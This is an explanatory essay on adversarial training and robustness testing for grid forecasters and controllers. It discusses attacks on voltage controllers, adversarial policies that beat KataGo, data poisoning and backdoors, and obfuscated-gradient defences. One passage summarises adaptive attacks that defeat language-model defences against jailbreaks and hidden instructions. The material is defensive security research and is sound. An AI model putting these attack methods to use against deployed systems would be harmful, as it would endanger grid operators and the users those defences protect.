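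Adversarial training of controllers mostly involves altering what the controller observes or how its environment responds (the dynamics). For example, a traffic-signal controller might receive false reports of waiting cars. With altered dynamics, the reports are correct, but cars might take longer to clear the junction than they normally do in the simulator. The developer can let an adversary choose either kind of alteration during training.

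The worst alteration is harder to find for a controller than for a forecast, because the damage may come later. A false reading that barely matters at noon could lead the controller to empty a battery that the grid needs in the evening. Most gradient searches simplify the problem by looking for the alteration that makes the next action as bad as possible.

### The 2026 voltage-control study

In *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, Chung and Zhang (2026) trained a controller for a simulated local distribution grid, the IEEE 123-bus test network. The controller set the inverters of twenty solar installations, along with capacitor banks, transformer taps and batteries, once an hour for 24 hours. The reward penalised voltages outside the normal range, energy losses and frequent switching. Chung and Zhang used 15 load profiles (ten for training, two for evaluation and three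 for testing) and varied the loads between 80% and 120% of their original values.

The attacker knew the controller completely and could change every voltage reading by up to 10% of the nominal voltage. Since the permitted range was 5% either side of nominal, a bus at the upper limit could appear to be at the lower one. The PGD attack adjusted the readings in 20 steps to push the controller towards the action it rated worst.

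Chung and Zhang compared a controller trained without attacks, one trained with FGSM attacks and one trained with PGD attacks. Training ran for 9,000 simulated days. Attacks began after the first 1,000 days, so that the controller could learn normal operation first, and then occurred with a probability of one half. Each test covered 50 simulated days.

| Training | Average reward without an attack | Voltage violations under FGSM | Voltage violations under PGD |
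|---|---|---|---|
| Without attacks | −7.11 | 3,000 | 5,437 |
| With FGSM | −6.88 | 0 | 257 |
| With PGD | −6.73 | 0 | 0 |

Rewards are negative because they consist of penalties, so values closer to zero are better. Under PGD attacks, the reward fell to −19.96 for the controller trained without attacks, −10.35 for the one trained with FGSM and −8.49 for the one trained with PGD.

This is a large improvement, and it apparently did not reduce performance in normal operation, where both adversarially trained controllers did slightly better than the ordinary one. Chung and Zhang suggest that the attacks made the controllers explore more situations during training. But the ordinary controller was a weak baseline. Even without an attack, it violated the voltage limits 650 times in 50 days, or about once every two hours. A well-tuned controller might have lost some performance instead.

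It is also somewhat puzzling that the PGD-trained controller avoided every violation, because under this attack a bus at 105% of nominal voltage and one at 95% can both show 100%, and no controller could tell them apart from that reading. Perhaps the controller learned to rely more on its other inputs (battery charge and its own previous settings), which were genuine, or to choose settings that suit a wide range of loads. Chung and Zhang don't examine this. If either explanation is right, the method would probably work less well on a grid where the correct settings depend heavily on the current voltages.

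Neither attack was the worst possible one. FGSM reduced the ordinary controller's reward to −23.34, lower than PGD did, but PGD caused more violations. An attacker may also have a goal that the violation count doesn't measure, such as wearing out equipment through frequent switching. The PGD-trained controller switched devices about 40% more often under FGSM than under PGD.

Chung and Zhang tested the controllers only against the two attack algorithms used in training, with the same settings. They didn't try changes above 10%, false battery readings or altered dynamics. Their attack changed each voltage reading separately, without requiring the readings to agree under the power flow equations, so a conventional bad-data check might have flagged some of them. They also didn't compare the controllers with a conventional voltage controller, or test them on a second grid or on real equipment.

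Chung and Zhang also summarise two related studies. Wang and Pal (2023) trained an attacker to find the smallest changes in inverter control settings that would destabilise a microgrid, a small grid that can run independently, and then trained a defence against it. This attack alters the microgrid's dynamics because it changes how the inverters respond to the grid. Chen, Cai and Meliopoulos (2025) trained a voltage controller on the worst cases within the prediction intervals for solar output and demand. Such cases can arise by chance as well as from an attack, so a controller trained this way could be useful even if nobody attacks the grid.

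### What it costs in accuracy

Image classifiers provide the most data on accuracy. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, records how often each model is right on unaltered images (clean accuracy) and under AutoAttack (robust accuracy). *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the clean accuracy of 186 RobustBench models with that of conventionally trained models of the same or similar design. The robust models' clean accuracy was on average 7.6 percentage points lower on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points lower on ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the gap was 17.5 points, or 14 points when counting only exact design matches.

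The 7.6-point gap is large relative to the error rate of conventional models on CIFAR-10. The robust models misclassified about 12.5% of unaltered images, roughly two and a half times as many as conventional models. The average includes older and weaker models, and about half of Bunzel's comparisons pair models of similar rather than identical design because nobody had published a figure for the exact design.

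Researchers disagree about whether this trade-off is avoidable. Bunzel cites theoretical work by Tsipras and colleagues, who argued that it is inherent, and later work by Pang and colleagues, who argued that a better definition of robustness could reconcile accuracy and robustness. The forecasters are an example of how the trade-off can be unavoidable. A is more accurate because it uses the difference between the two readings, but the attacker can distort that difference, and any model that ignores it loses useful information.

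Adversarially trained models may be less accurate than conventional ones partly because they are too small. *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (2022) found that the gap was significant but narrowed with larger models, and suggested that still larger ones might close it. On ImageNet, the average clean accuracy of robust models rose from 63% for those published in 2019 to 77% for those published in 2024, according to Bunzel. The best conventional model reaches 91%.

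Adversarial training can improve accuracy if ordinary training leaves room for it. In the digit experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues, the error rate on unaltered digits fell from 0.94% to 0.84%. Counting on a similar gain would be unwise for a forecast that engineers have tuned for years. If accuracy falls, a grid operator pays for it every day by buying more reserve or using it more often, but benefits from the training only if someone attacks.

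### Model size, computing time and overfitting

Very small models may not learn to withstand attacks at all. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained against PGD gave the same answer for every image, although ordinary training of the same networks worked well. In adversarial training, a model has to separate whole regions around the training cases rather than single points, which takes a more complicated boundary. That could be a problem for the small pre-trained models that CISA describes in local grid controllers, where hardware is limited.

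Training also takes longer because each search step requires another forward and backward pass through the network. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) report in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that the usual ten-step search makes a training iteration take nine times as much computation. The finished model needs no more computation to run than a conventional one of the same size. For a demand forecast with a few hundred inputs, the extra training time probably matters little, even with frequent retraining. It matters more for a car's perception model, which may take weeks to train even without adversarial training.

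Developers could save time by training with FGSM, but the model may then overfit to that one attack. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained with large FGSM alterations had no robustness against PGD, because FGSM produces only a narrow type of alteration and the networks learned to recognise it. The problem is milder with small alterations, because the loss is then often close enough to linear for FGSM and PGD to find similar examples. In the voltage-control study, the FGSM-trained controller had no violations under FGSM and 257 under PGD.

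Training with PGD has held up better. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained with seven-step PGD classified 50.0% of images correctly under the same attack and 45.8% when they extended the attack to twenty steps. RobustBench later measured 44.0% for their method with AutoAttack. The first estimate was therefore a few points too high, but most of the measured robustness remained. These results cover only alterations within the limit used for training, and the model can still fail against other kinds of attack.

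### The best results on image benchmarks

A conventionally trained network on RobustBench correctly classifies 94.8% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images but none under attack. Adversarial training has considerably improved accuracy under attack, known as robust accuracy, but progress has been slow. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) report in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* that robust accuracy rose from 44% to 71% in six years.

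As of July 2026, the highest figures on the leaderboard, as Bunzel reports them, were:

| Benchmark | Largest change per colour value | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.12% |

The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so either progress has stalled or researchers have stopped submitting their models. Some researchers have reported robust accuracy above 62% on ImageNet with very large models trained on images from across the web.

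These percentages don't carry over to power grids, where models have fewer inputs and the physical constraints are different. But they show how far the method falls short on a simple task that researchers have worked on for years. If a model is vulnerable in a quarter of situations, an attacker can wait for one of those situations to occur.

More computing power seems unlikely to solve the problem. Debenedetti and colleagues found that more computation improves adversarial training less than ordinary training, and that some leading results were difficult to reproduce exactly. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of different sizes on different amounts of artificial image data and fitted a formula to the results. They trained their best model on 300 million artificial images, and it reached about 74% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off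 near 90%, and that matching human performance would take around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times the number used for their best model.

In a small experiment by Bartoldson and colleagues, people also reached only about 90% accuracy on the altered images. In roughly a tenth of cases, the attack had changed the picture so much that the original label no longer fitted, even though every colour value was within the limit. A classifier that gives the new, sensible answer for such an image is marked wrong. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that researchers need to change the attacks to produce only images that still match their labels.

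## Attacks the model was not trained on

After adversarial training, a model withstands most of the altered inputs that its developers found. A safety guarantee would have to cover every altered input an attacker could produce, in every state of the grid or the road. Adversarial training can't provide this, for three reasons:

- Developers choose the perturbation set, and the model trains only on alterations within it.
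- The search for the worst alteration in that set may miss it.
- The training cases are only a sample of the situations the model will face.

An attacker isn't bound by these limits and can use another kind of alteration, find one that the search missed, or wait for a situation that the training data didn't contain. A model could still withstand such an attack, just as a good forecasting model works on days that weren't in its training data. Most of the evidence on whether models do so comes from images and games.

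### Other kinds of alteration

Besides limiting the change to each value (ℓ∞), image researchers often limit the overall length of the alteration (ℓ2) or the sum of the sizes of all the changes (ℓ1). Even a very simple model can do well under one limit and badly under another.

Forecasters A and B predict demand from two load readings, and a new forecaster, C, just repeats the latest reading. As before, the true readings are 30.0 and 29.8 GW, demand turns out to be 30.2 GW, and the operator holds 1 GW of reserve.

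| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (latest, earlier reading) | 1.5, −0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 0 |
| Error without an attack | 0.1 GW | 0.3 GW | 0.2 GW |
| Worst error if each reading can shift by 0.5 GW | 1.1 GW | 0.8 GW | 0.7 GW |
| Worst error if the shifts can add up to 1 GW | 1.6 GW | 0.8 GW | 1.2 GW |

A developer who trained against shifts of 0.5 GW in each reading would choose C. If an attacker then shifted only the latest reading, by the whole 1 GW, C's error would exceed the reserve, but B's would not.

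According to *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025), training a neural network against a single type of attack works against that type, but making the network more robust to one type can make it less robust to another. Researchers have therefore tried training against several types at once. They measure success by union accuracy, the share of images that a model classifies correctly under every type of attack. *S2O* (2026) points out that union accuracy can't exceed the model's accuracy under the type it handles worst.

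Results are still poor on harder tasks. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) presents a network that sends each image to specialised subnetworks. On CIFAR-100, its union accuracy over the three limits was 18.23%, compared with 15.86% and 15.21% for two earlier methods. The network classified 73.58% of unaltered images correctly and 28.40% under ℓ1 attacks. So more than a third of the images that survived the ℓ1 attack failed under at least one of the other two, although the network was designed to withstand all three. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) notes that even the three limits together can't represent many realistic variations in images.

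Controllers have more weak points than classifiers, and Wu and colleagues found that defences in reinforcement learning are largely tailored to specific attacks. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested a defence designed for manipulated environments against hostile agents that took part in the same simulation, and the defence had no effect on them. The equivalent on a road would be a traffic-signal controller that copes with false vehicle reports but not with real cars that an attacker drives in an unusual pattern.

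An attacker could also stop a controller from using some of its equipment. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) removed moves from programs that had learned small games, mostly simplified poker, by playing against themselves. Removing carefully chosen moves did 2.2 times as much damage as removing random ones in a game with 50 states, and 4.8 times as much in one with 5,531. The programs did not recover with further training. A voltage controller trained on false readings might also cope badly if an attacker blocked its commands to a capacitor bank.

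### Weak spots that the search misses

PGD misses some harmful alterations of ordinary photographs, as the comparison with AutoAttack showed. Some training methods make this worse by making the model's gradients less useful to the search. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) trained image classifiers with rewards instead of the usual labelled examples. Gradient searches then had trouble finding adversarial examples, but the examples still existed. Attackers could find them by preparing alterations on a conventionally trained substitute model or by using a search that needs no gradients.

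A developer who relied on a gradient search would have overestimated how robust these classifiers were. Combining the reward-based training with adversarial training still gave the strongest overall results in the study.

### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak players

The most thorough test of whether defences carry over to new attacks comes from Go, a board game in which two players place stones and capture groups by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned mainly by playing against itself. Before each move, it searches possible continuations, and its strength depends largely on the amount of search, counted in visits. At 4,096 visits, it normally plays much better than any human.

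In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary by playing it against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could see the output of KataGo's network for any position, but not its parameters. It learned to trick KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search.

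Wang and colleagues then added a fixed rule that stopped KataGo from passing while this could still change the result. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against the protected version. But when they repeated the training against that version, they got a different attack, in which the adversary lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. This cyclic attack won 97% of games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits. It still won 72% at ten million visits, a setting that takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

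The adversary plays Go badly enough that amateurs beat it. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, and this estimate often fell only one move before KataGo lost the ring. If a model in a control room failed in the same way, operators who relied on its confidence to alert them would have almost no warning.

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023, the old adversary won none of 50 games against the retrained program at 32 visits. After Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different ring of stones.

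Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. They attacked later versions of KataGo that had trained on cyclic positions for more than twice as long. They also ran nine rounds in which a version of KataGo trained against the latest adversary and a new adversary then trained against it. Finally, they built a Go program with a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the design of KataGo's network was to blame. Every defence lost to newly trained adversaries:

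| Program under attack | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of training | Cyclic, final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds of training | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

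In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. The developers added positions from this attack and from the 65% cyclic attack to KataGo's training in early 2024, but the May version still lost to an attack that used a larger ring. The program from the nine rounds usually beat the adversaries it had trained against, but an adversary that had never played its earlier versions beat it in 81% of games. Training that adversary took less than 5% of the computation used to train the program.

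More search did help. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research by the institute FAR.AI, reports that the 65% win rate fell to 27% at 65,536 visits. The adversary with the 81% win rate won only 4% of games when its opponent used 4,096 visits.

Most of the successful attacks used some form of ring, and people can easily defend against all of them. KataGo's developer, David Wu, explains in a comment on *Beyond the Board* that rings come in a huge number of variations and rarely occur when the program plays itself. The program therefore sees too few rings to learn them well, and what it learns from ordinary positions doesn't carry over to them. An adversary finds one or two of the resulting flaws more or less by chance and has no incentive to find the others. If he is right, adding one more ring to the training data fixes the flaw for that ring but leaves many similar flaws.

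Results since then are mixed. Ju, Wu and colleagues (*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, 2024) combined KataGo's type of network with transformer blocks and reduced the attack's estimated success rate from 70.44% to 23.91%. They measured this on 24 existing games, so no adversary had a chance to adapt to the new network. KataGo remains extremely strong. The Korea Times (*Humans strike back*, 2026) reports that the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it 2–1 in July 2026, but with a two-stone head start and after months of study. Shin said he still couldn't be confident of beating it consistently on those terms.

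### From the Go board to the control room

Go should be easier to defend than a power grid in several respects. Tseng and colleagues point out that the attacker can only make legal moves and that KataGo is far better than people at ordinary play. Playing well also doesn't fundamentally conflict with playing robustly, whereas a grid forecaster may have to give up accuracy for robustness.

Like KataGo, a grid controller makes a sequence of decisions and usually trains in simulation, where dangerous situations may be rare. Attackers can also have similar access to the model. *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (2025) notes that operators increasingly run load forecasts on cloud platforms. It assumes a black-box attacker who can query the forecasting model without breaking into the operator's network.

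But attacking a grid is harder than attacking a Go program in important ways. The Go adversary saw the whole board and made every second move. An attacker who has taken over three substations can alter only their readings, and the residual check rejects most combinations of false values. The Go adversary could also lose thousands of practice games without consequence, while a failed attack on a grid may raise an alarm and end the attacker's access. To practise safely, the attacker would need a good simulation of the grid and a copy of the model or a substitute.

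Physical laws limit an attacker much less when a model uses data from outside the grid, because no equation like Kirchhoff's current law ties tomorrow's price or wind speed to a meter reading in a substation. *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* (2026) studied attacks on electricity price forecasts that industrial plants use to decide when to consume power. The attacks were meant to be inconspicuous and still changed the forecasts significantly.

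The Go results are therefore good evidence that a defence against known attacks may not generalise, even to new attacks that a person would see as almost identical. They are much weaker evidence that someone with few resources could find a new attack on a real grid controller. A controller with few inputs and tight physical constraints may also have far fewer hidden weaknesses than a Go program.

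### Poisoned training data

Adversarial training assumes that the answers in the training data are correct. In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (2026), for instance, a forecaster learns to produce the original targets from altered inputs. If an attacker has tampered with those targets, the training teaches the forecaster to give the wrong answer more reliably.

*A Self-scaled Approximate ℓ0 Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection* (2025) examines tampering with historical load data. In one test, the attack increases a randomly chosen share of the load values by a fixed percentage, and models fitted to such data tend to overestimate demand. If an attacker raised 10% of the values by 20%, the average would rise by 2%. For a grid with a demand of 30 GW, that is a bias of about 0.6 GW every day, and the attacker would not need to alter any live readings.

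Poisoning can also plant a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until a particular pattern appears in its inputs. *Mind the Intention* (2026) studies backdoors in forecasts used to run local distribution networks and calls for more research on defences. Adversarial training might remove a backdoor if the trigger lies within the perturbation set and the search finds it, but it would miss a larger trigger. Defences against poisoning have to start before training, with control over who can change the archive and checks for implausible values. These checks could still miss a small, steady increase that produces no outliers.

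### When the grid changes

A robust model can lose its robustness when the system it controls changes, even if the model and its data stay the same. Chung and Zhang trained their voltage controllers with twenty solar installations at fixed places on one local grid. Suppose homeowners added solar panels at the far end of a line. Voltage there used to sag in the afternoon because power flowed only towards customers, but on sunny days it may now rise because power flows back. Some settings that were safe under every attack in training could then push the voltage over the limit.

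A change in the grid's topology (how its lines connect) can also change which attacks pass the residual check. In the toy grid with two meters, the readings were s and 2s, so false data passed the check if it had the form (c, 2c). If the operator reconnected a line and the second meter then read 3s, the undetectable alterations would have the form (c, 3c). The residual check would then catch the old alterations, and a model trained on them would have had no training on the new ones that the check misses. The same happens in a large grid because the matrix H depends on the topology.

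Operators compare forecasts with actual demand, so they would notice a drop in ordinary accuracy within days, but nothing in normal operation would show them a drop in robustness. Some detectors around the model may weaken at the same time. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* notes that most detectors from control theory rely on a model of the system and assume that its statistical behaviour stays constant.

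This makes it risky to establish robustness only once, before delivery. After a large solar park connects or a new line opens, the developer should at least repeat the attacks on updated grid data and retrain the model if it fails. How quickly robustness fades in practice is uncertain. Chung and Zhang didn't move the solar installations or change the network, so their results can't be used to estimate this.

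### Is it enough to make attacks more expensive?

Defenders of adversarial training can accept all of this and still recommend it, because few security measures come with a guarantee. A lock is useful even though a skilled burglar can open it, because most burglars aren't skilled and the lock slows down those who are.

The Go experiments partly support this view. Wang and colleagues found that each gain in win rate took more computation against the retrained KataGo than against the original, and they think much more training could plausibly make attacks impractical. Defending against one fixed attack took little computation. Tseng and colleagues suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program fully, although in their nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as training the defence.

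A better defence can also keep its advantage when the attacker responds to it. *Robustness as a Transferable Skill* (2026) compared two ways of taking defences learned on other tasks and reusing them in robots that act on camera images. The researchers attacked the robots with disruptive patches in the images, then optimised new patches against each defended robot. With the better method, the robots completed 81.2% of one group of tasks instead of 61.4%, and 46.6% of a harder group instead of 28.6%. These gains were about as large as those against the old patches. Every attack had the same computing budget, so the experiment doesn't show what an attacker with a larger budget could do.

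This seems only to shift the question to how much the extra cost matters to the attackers an operator worries about. The separately trained adversary won over 60% of its games at 256 visits after 500 days of computing on a single graphics processor. At an assumed rental price of a dollar an hour, those 12,000 hours would cost about $12,000. That might deter an amateur, but not a government that wants to cause a blackout. Computing is probably a small part of the cost of attacking a grid, since the attacker first has to gain access to the meters or data feeds.

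Adversarial training looks worthwhile where it reduces accuracy only slightly, because it removes the weaknesses that are easiest to find and makes published attacks less useful. It becomes dangerous if the operator gives up other protection in return. Forecaster B's worst error in training was 0.8 GW. An operator who cut the reserve from 1 GW to 0.8 GW because of that figure would run short if an attacker shifted each reading by 0.6 GW instead of 0.5 GW.

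## What testing against known attacks can show

An operator who buys a forecasting model or a controller usually had no part in training it, but can still test the finished model by running attacks against it and counting how many succeed. Any success proves a weakness. If every attack fails, the value of the result depends on how good the attacks were and how many situations the test covered.

### Why measured robustness is an upper bound

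If a tester finds one alteration in the perturbation set that leads to an unacceptable output, this proves that the model isn't robust at that input. If the tester finds none, there may be none, or the search may have been too weak. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) points out that one working attack is enough to show that a defence fails, while a defender has to show that no attack can succeed.

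Let R be the share of test cases in which no allowed alteration succeeds, and let R_A be the share in which every attack in a chosen collection A fails. Then

R ≤ R_A

because a case that is truly robust survives every attack. R_A is the empirical robustness that a test measures. Adding another attack to the collection can lower it or leave it unchanged, but can never raise it.

Scoring attacks separately can overstate a model's robustness. Suppose two attacks each succeed in 20 of 100 grid situations. The model seems 80% robust against each attack. But if the attacks succeeded in different situations, an attacker who can choose between them succeeds in 40, and the model is at most 60% robust. Athalye and colleagues therefore suggest scoring each case by the attack that worked best on it.

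The bound holds only if a real attacker could achieve every success counted, so the tester shouldn't count false readings that the residual check would reject. The bound also applies only to the cases tested, and a different sample of days could give a higher or lower figure.

### Defences that block the search

Most tests use the gradient to find harmful alterations, so a model can do well because its gradient doesn't help find them. Forecaster A weights the latest load reading by 1.5 and the earlier one by −0.5. Suppose its developer adds a step that rounds both readings to the nearest 0.1 GW. A tiny change in a reading now usually has no effect on the forecast, so the gradient is zero. FGSM therefore leaves the readings unchanged, and the test would measure only the normal error of 0.1 GW.

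The old attack still works because the harmful readings, 29.5 and 30.3 GW, are already round numbers, so rounding leaves them unchanged and the error is still 1.1 GW. The developer has disabled the test without protecting the forecast. A tester who notices the rounding can find the worst alteration immediately by running the model normally but calculating the gradient as if the rounding step weren't there. Athalye and colleagues used a general version of this method, replacing the obstructive step with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient.

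A defence has obfuscated gradients when its design keeps an attack from getting useful gradients. Steps like rounding can cause this, and so can randomness. If a defence changes its input at random each time, one gradient reflects only one random draw, so the tester has to average over many. Very long chains of calculation can also make the gradient vanish or explode.

Athalye and colleagues examined thermometer encoding, a defence that replaces each colour value in an image with a row of ones and zeros. Its developers combined it with adversarial training and measured 80% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. Athalye and colleagues reproduced that result with the developers' own attack, then reduced accuracy to 30% with a stronger one. An adversarially trained network without the encoding was about 50% accurate under attack. Adding the encoding had made the model less robust, because the model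 had trained only against the weaker attack.

A developer can also cause the problem by accident. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) describes a classifier that assigned its answers probabilities so close to 100% that the computer rounded almost the whole gradient to zero. PGD was ineffective against it. Dividing all the classifier's internal scores by a constant changed none of its decisions, but PGD then found many more adversarial examples.

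Athalye and colleagues list five signs that a search is stuck:

- An attack with one step works better than an attack with many.
- An attacker who can only submit inputs does better than one who knows the whole model.
- Random alterations succeed where the gradient search finds nothing.
- A much larger limit on the alteration doesn't lead to more successes.
- Some attacks fail even with no limit at all.

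The last sign is easy to check in a false-data detector. A tester who may replace every reading can copy in a complete set of genuine readings from another day. If a detector appears to catch every unlimited attack, it probably hasn't been tested against a proper one.

The voltage-control study by Chung and Zhang shows the first sign, since FGSM reduced the ordinary controller's reward further than PGD did. The explanation may be harmless, because their PGD attack didn't aim directly at the reward. Still, an attack that did would probably have found worse cases.

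Passing these checks doesn't prove that the gradient is useful. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) criticise researchers for treating the five signs as a conclusive test, because some defences obstruct the search without showing those signs.

### Re-evaluations of published defences

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted in 2018 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The defences' developers claimed that all nine could withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the model, but offered no proofs. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The team's new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially, within the limits each defence's developers had set. The two defences that held up were both forms of adversarial training, including the method of Mądry and colleagues. This result is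 a large part of why adversarial training became the standard defence.

Researchers responded by testing more defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of new defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They attacked thirteen recent defences, almost all of which had passed an adaptive test. They got past every one and found that most added no robustness.

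This is the more worrying result, because these developers had tried to test their defences properly. Many had reused an attack that defeated an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were consistently simpler than those the developers had tried. They usually looked for the one or two components the defence depended on, then chose a loss function that accurately measured whether the attack was succeeding. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen defences, and they conclude that adaptive attacks can't be automated. They chose defences that each illustrated a different idea, so the study doesn't show what share of all published defences would fail.

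The same pattern has since appeared with language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-tested twelve defences meant to stop people from extracting harmful content or slipping hidden instructions into the text a model reads. Most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. One defence, trained on examples of attacks, let through 2% of a fixed set of known attacks but 96% of the adapted ones.

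Nasr and colleagues think developers have become less careful than image researchers were, because many now test only against a fixed list of old attacks. Such a list stops being a good test as soon as developers start training on it. Nasr and colleagues say an evaluation can at best "fail to prove that the defense is broken", and that it is credible only if the tester tried hard to break it.

It isn't clear how far these failure rates apply to power grids. Defences of grid models may survive adaptive attacks more often, because an attacker has to get past the residual check, whereas someone attacking a language model can write anything. But in the Go experiments, strict rules about legal moves didn't protect the programs from new adversaries, and there appears to be no comparable re-evaluation of published defences for grid models.

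### Standard attack suites

Designing a new attack for every model takes skill and time, so researchers also use fixed collections of attacks. The best known, Croce and Hein's AutoAttack, runs four attacks on each image and counts the model as robust on that image only if all four fail.

Two of the attacks are improved versions of PGD. Ordinary PGD uses a fixed step size, and its result depends heavily on how well the tester chose it. Both improved versions start with steps twice the limit ε and check progress at set points. If fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving, they halve the step size and continue from the best point so far.

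The two versions use different loss functions. One uses the standard loss for classifiers, which can become too flat when the model is very confident. The other was designed to avoid that problem. If z_y is the score of the correct class and z₁ ≥ z₂ ≥ z₃ are the three highest scores, this loss is

−(z_y − highest score of any other class) / (z₁ − z₃)

Multiplying all the scores by a constant scales the numerator and denominator of the fraction equally, so this loss doesn't flatten when a model is overconfident. The loss is positive only when the classifier is wrong.

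The third attack looks for the smallest alteration that changes the answer. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It tries up to 5,000 random changes per image and keeps those that help the attack, so it can expose a model that seems robust only because it obstructs the gradient search.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases it found lower robustness than the original paper reported, and for 13 models the reduction was more than 10%. AutoAttack has no parameters for the tester to set, which removes one common source of error and makes results easier to compare. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), RobustBench lists the best known accuracy figure for each model next to its AutoAttack result, since another attack may lower accuracy further.

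Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test and don't claim it is the strongest possible attack. A fixed suite can't exploit features specific to one defence, and developers can tune a model until it passes.

AutoAttack also doesn't fit most infrastructure models without changes. A demand forecast has no classes. A detector that chooses between "alarm" and "no alarm" has only two scores, too few to calculate the loss above, which needs three. Many of the suite's alterations would also fail the residual check. A grid operator could keep the general design, which runs several different searches, at least one of them without gradients, and scores them together for each case. But the operator would have to rewrite the attacks to produce readings that are consistent with each other under the power flow equations.

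### What a run without failures proves

A test can also mislead because it covers too few situations. Suppose a controller fails in a fraction p of situations and a tester tries n of them, chosen independently. The chance of seeing no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 0.1%. If the true rate were higher, there would be less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures in that many trials.

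A failure rate of 0.1% sounds low, but a controller that decides every 15 minutes makes 35,040 decisions a year.

| Independent trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a year that the bound still allows |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 348 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 35 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 3.5 |
| 105,000 | 0.003% | 1 |

The true number may be far lower, even zero, but the test can't show this. Data points in real tests are also rarely independent. A month of operation contains about 3,000 quarter-hours, but each resembles the one before, and data from July gives little information about January.

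The PGD-trained voltage controller in Chung and Zhang's study had no violations under PGD attack in 50 simulated days. If each day is treated as an independent trial, the 95% upper confidence bound on the daily probability of a violation is 5.8%, or about 21 days per year. This bound is optimistic because the test days came from only three load profiles.

These calculations assume that future inputs arise in the same way as the test inputs. They don't apply when an attacker searches for a rare failure and then repeats it. If one situation in a million causes a failure, 3,000 random trials have a 0.3% chance of including it.

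Sampling is still useful if the tester tries an attack in each sampled situation instead of just observing it. If the attack fails in 3,000 randomly chosen situations, it would probably work in fewer than 0.1% of similar situations. An attacker who can wait for those situations might still have 35 opportunities a year. The 0.1% estimate also applies only to the attack that was tested.

### Very low failure rates

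Software engineers met the same limit long before machine learning became common. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked how to confirm the reliability that some safety-critical systems require. Their examples include a maximum of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour for civil aircraft and 10⁻¹² failures per hour for a processor in urban trains. By the formula above, confirming a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour through testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

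Finding and fixing faults improves reliability less and less as testing continues. In data from a command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 time units after 40 failures and 1,054 after 130. The estimate rose less than fourfold while total testing rose almost twelvefold. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, and the remaining ones are harder to find and improve reliability less when fixed. In data on some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

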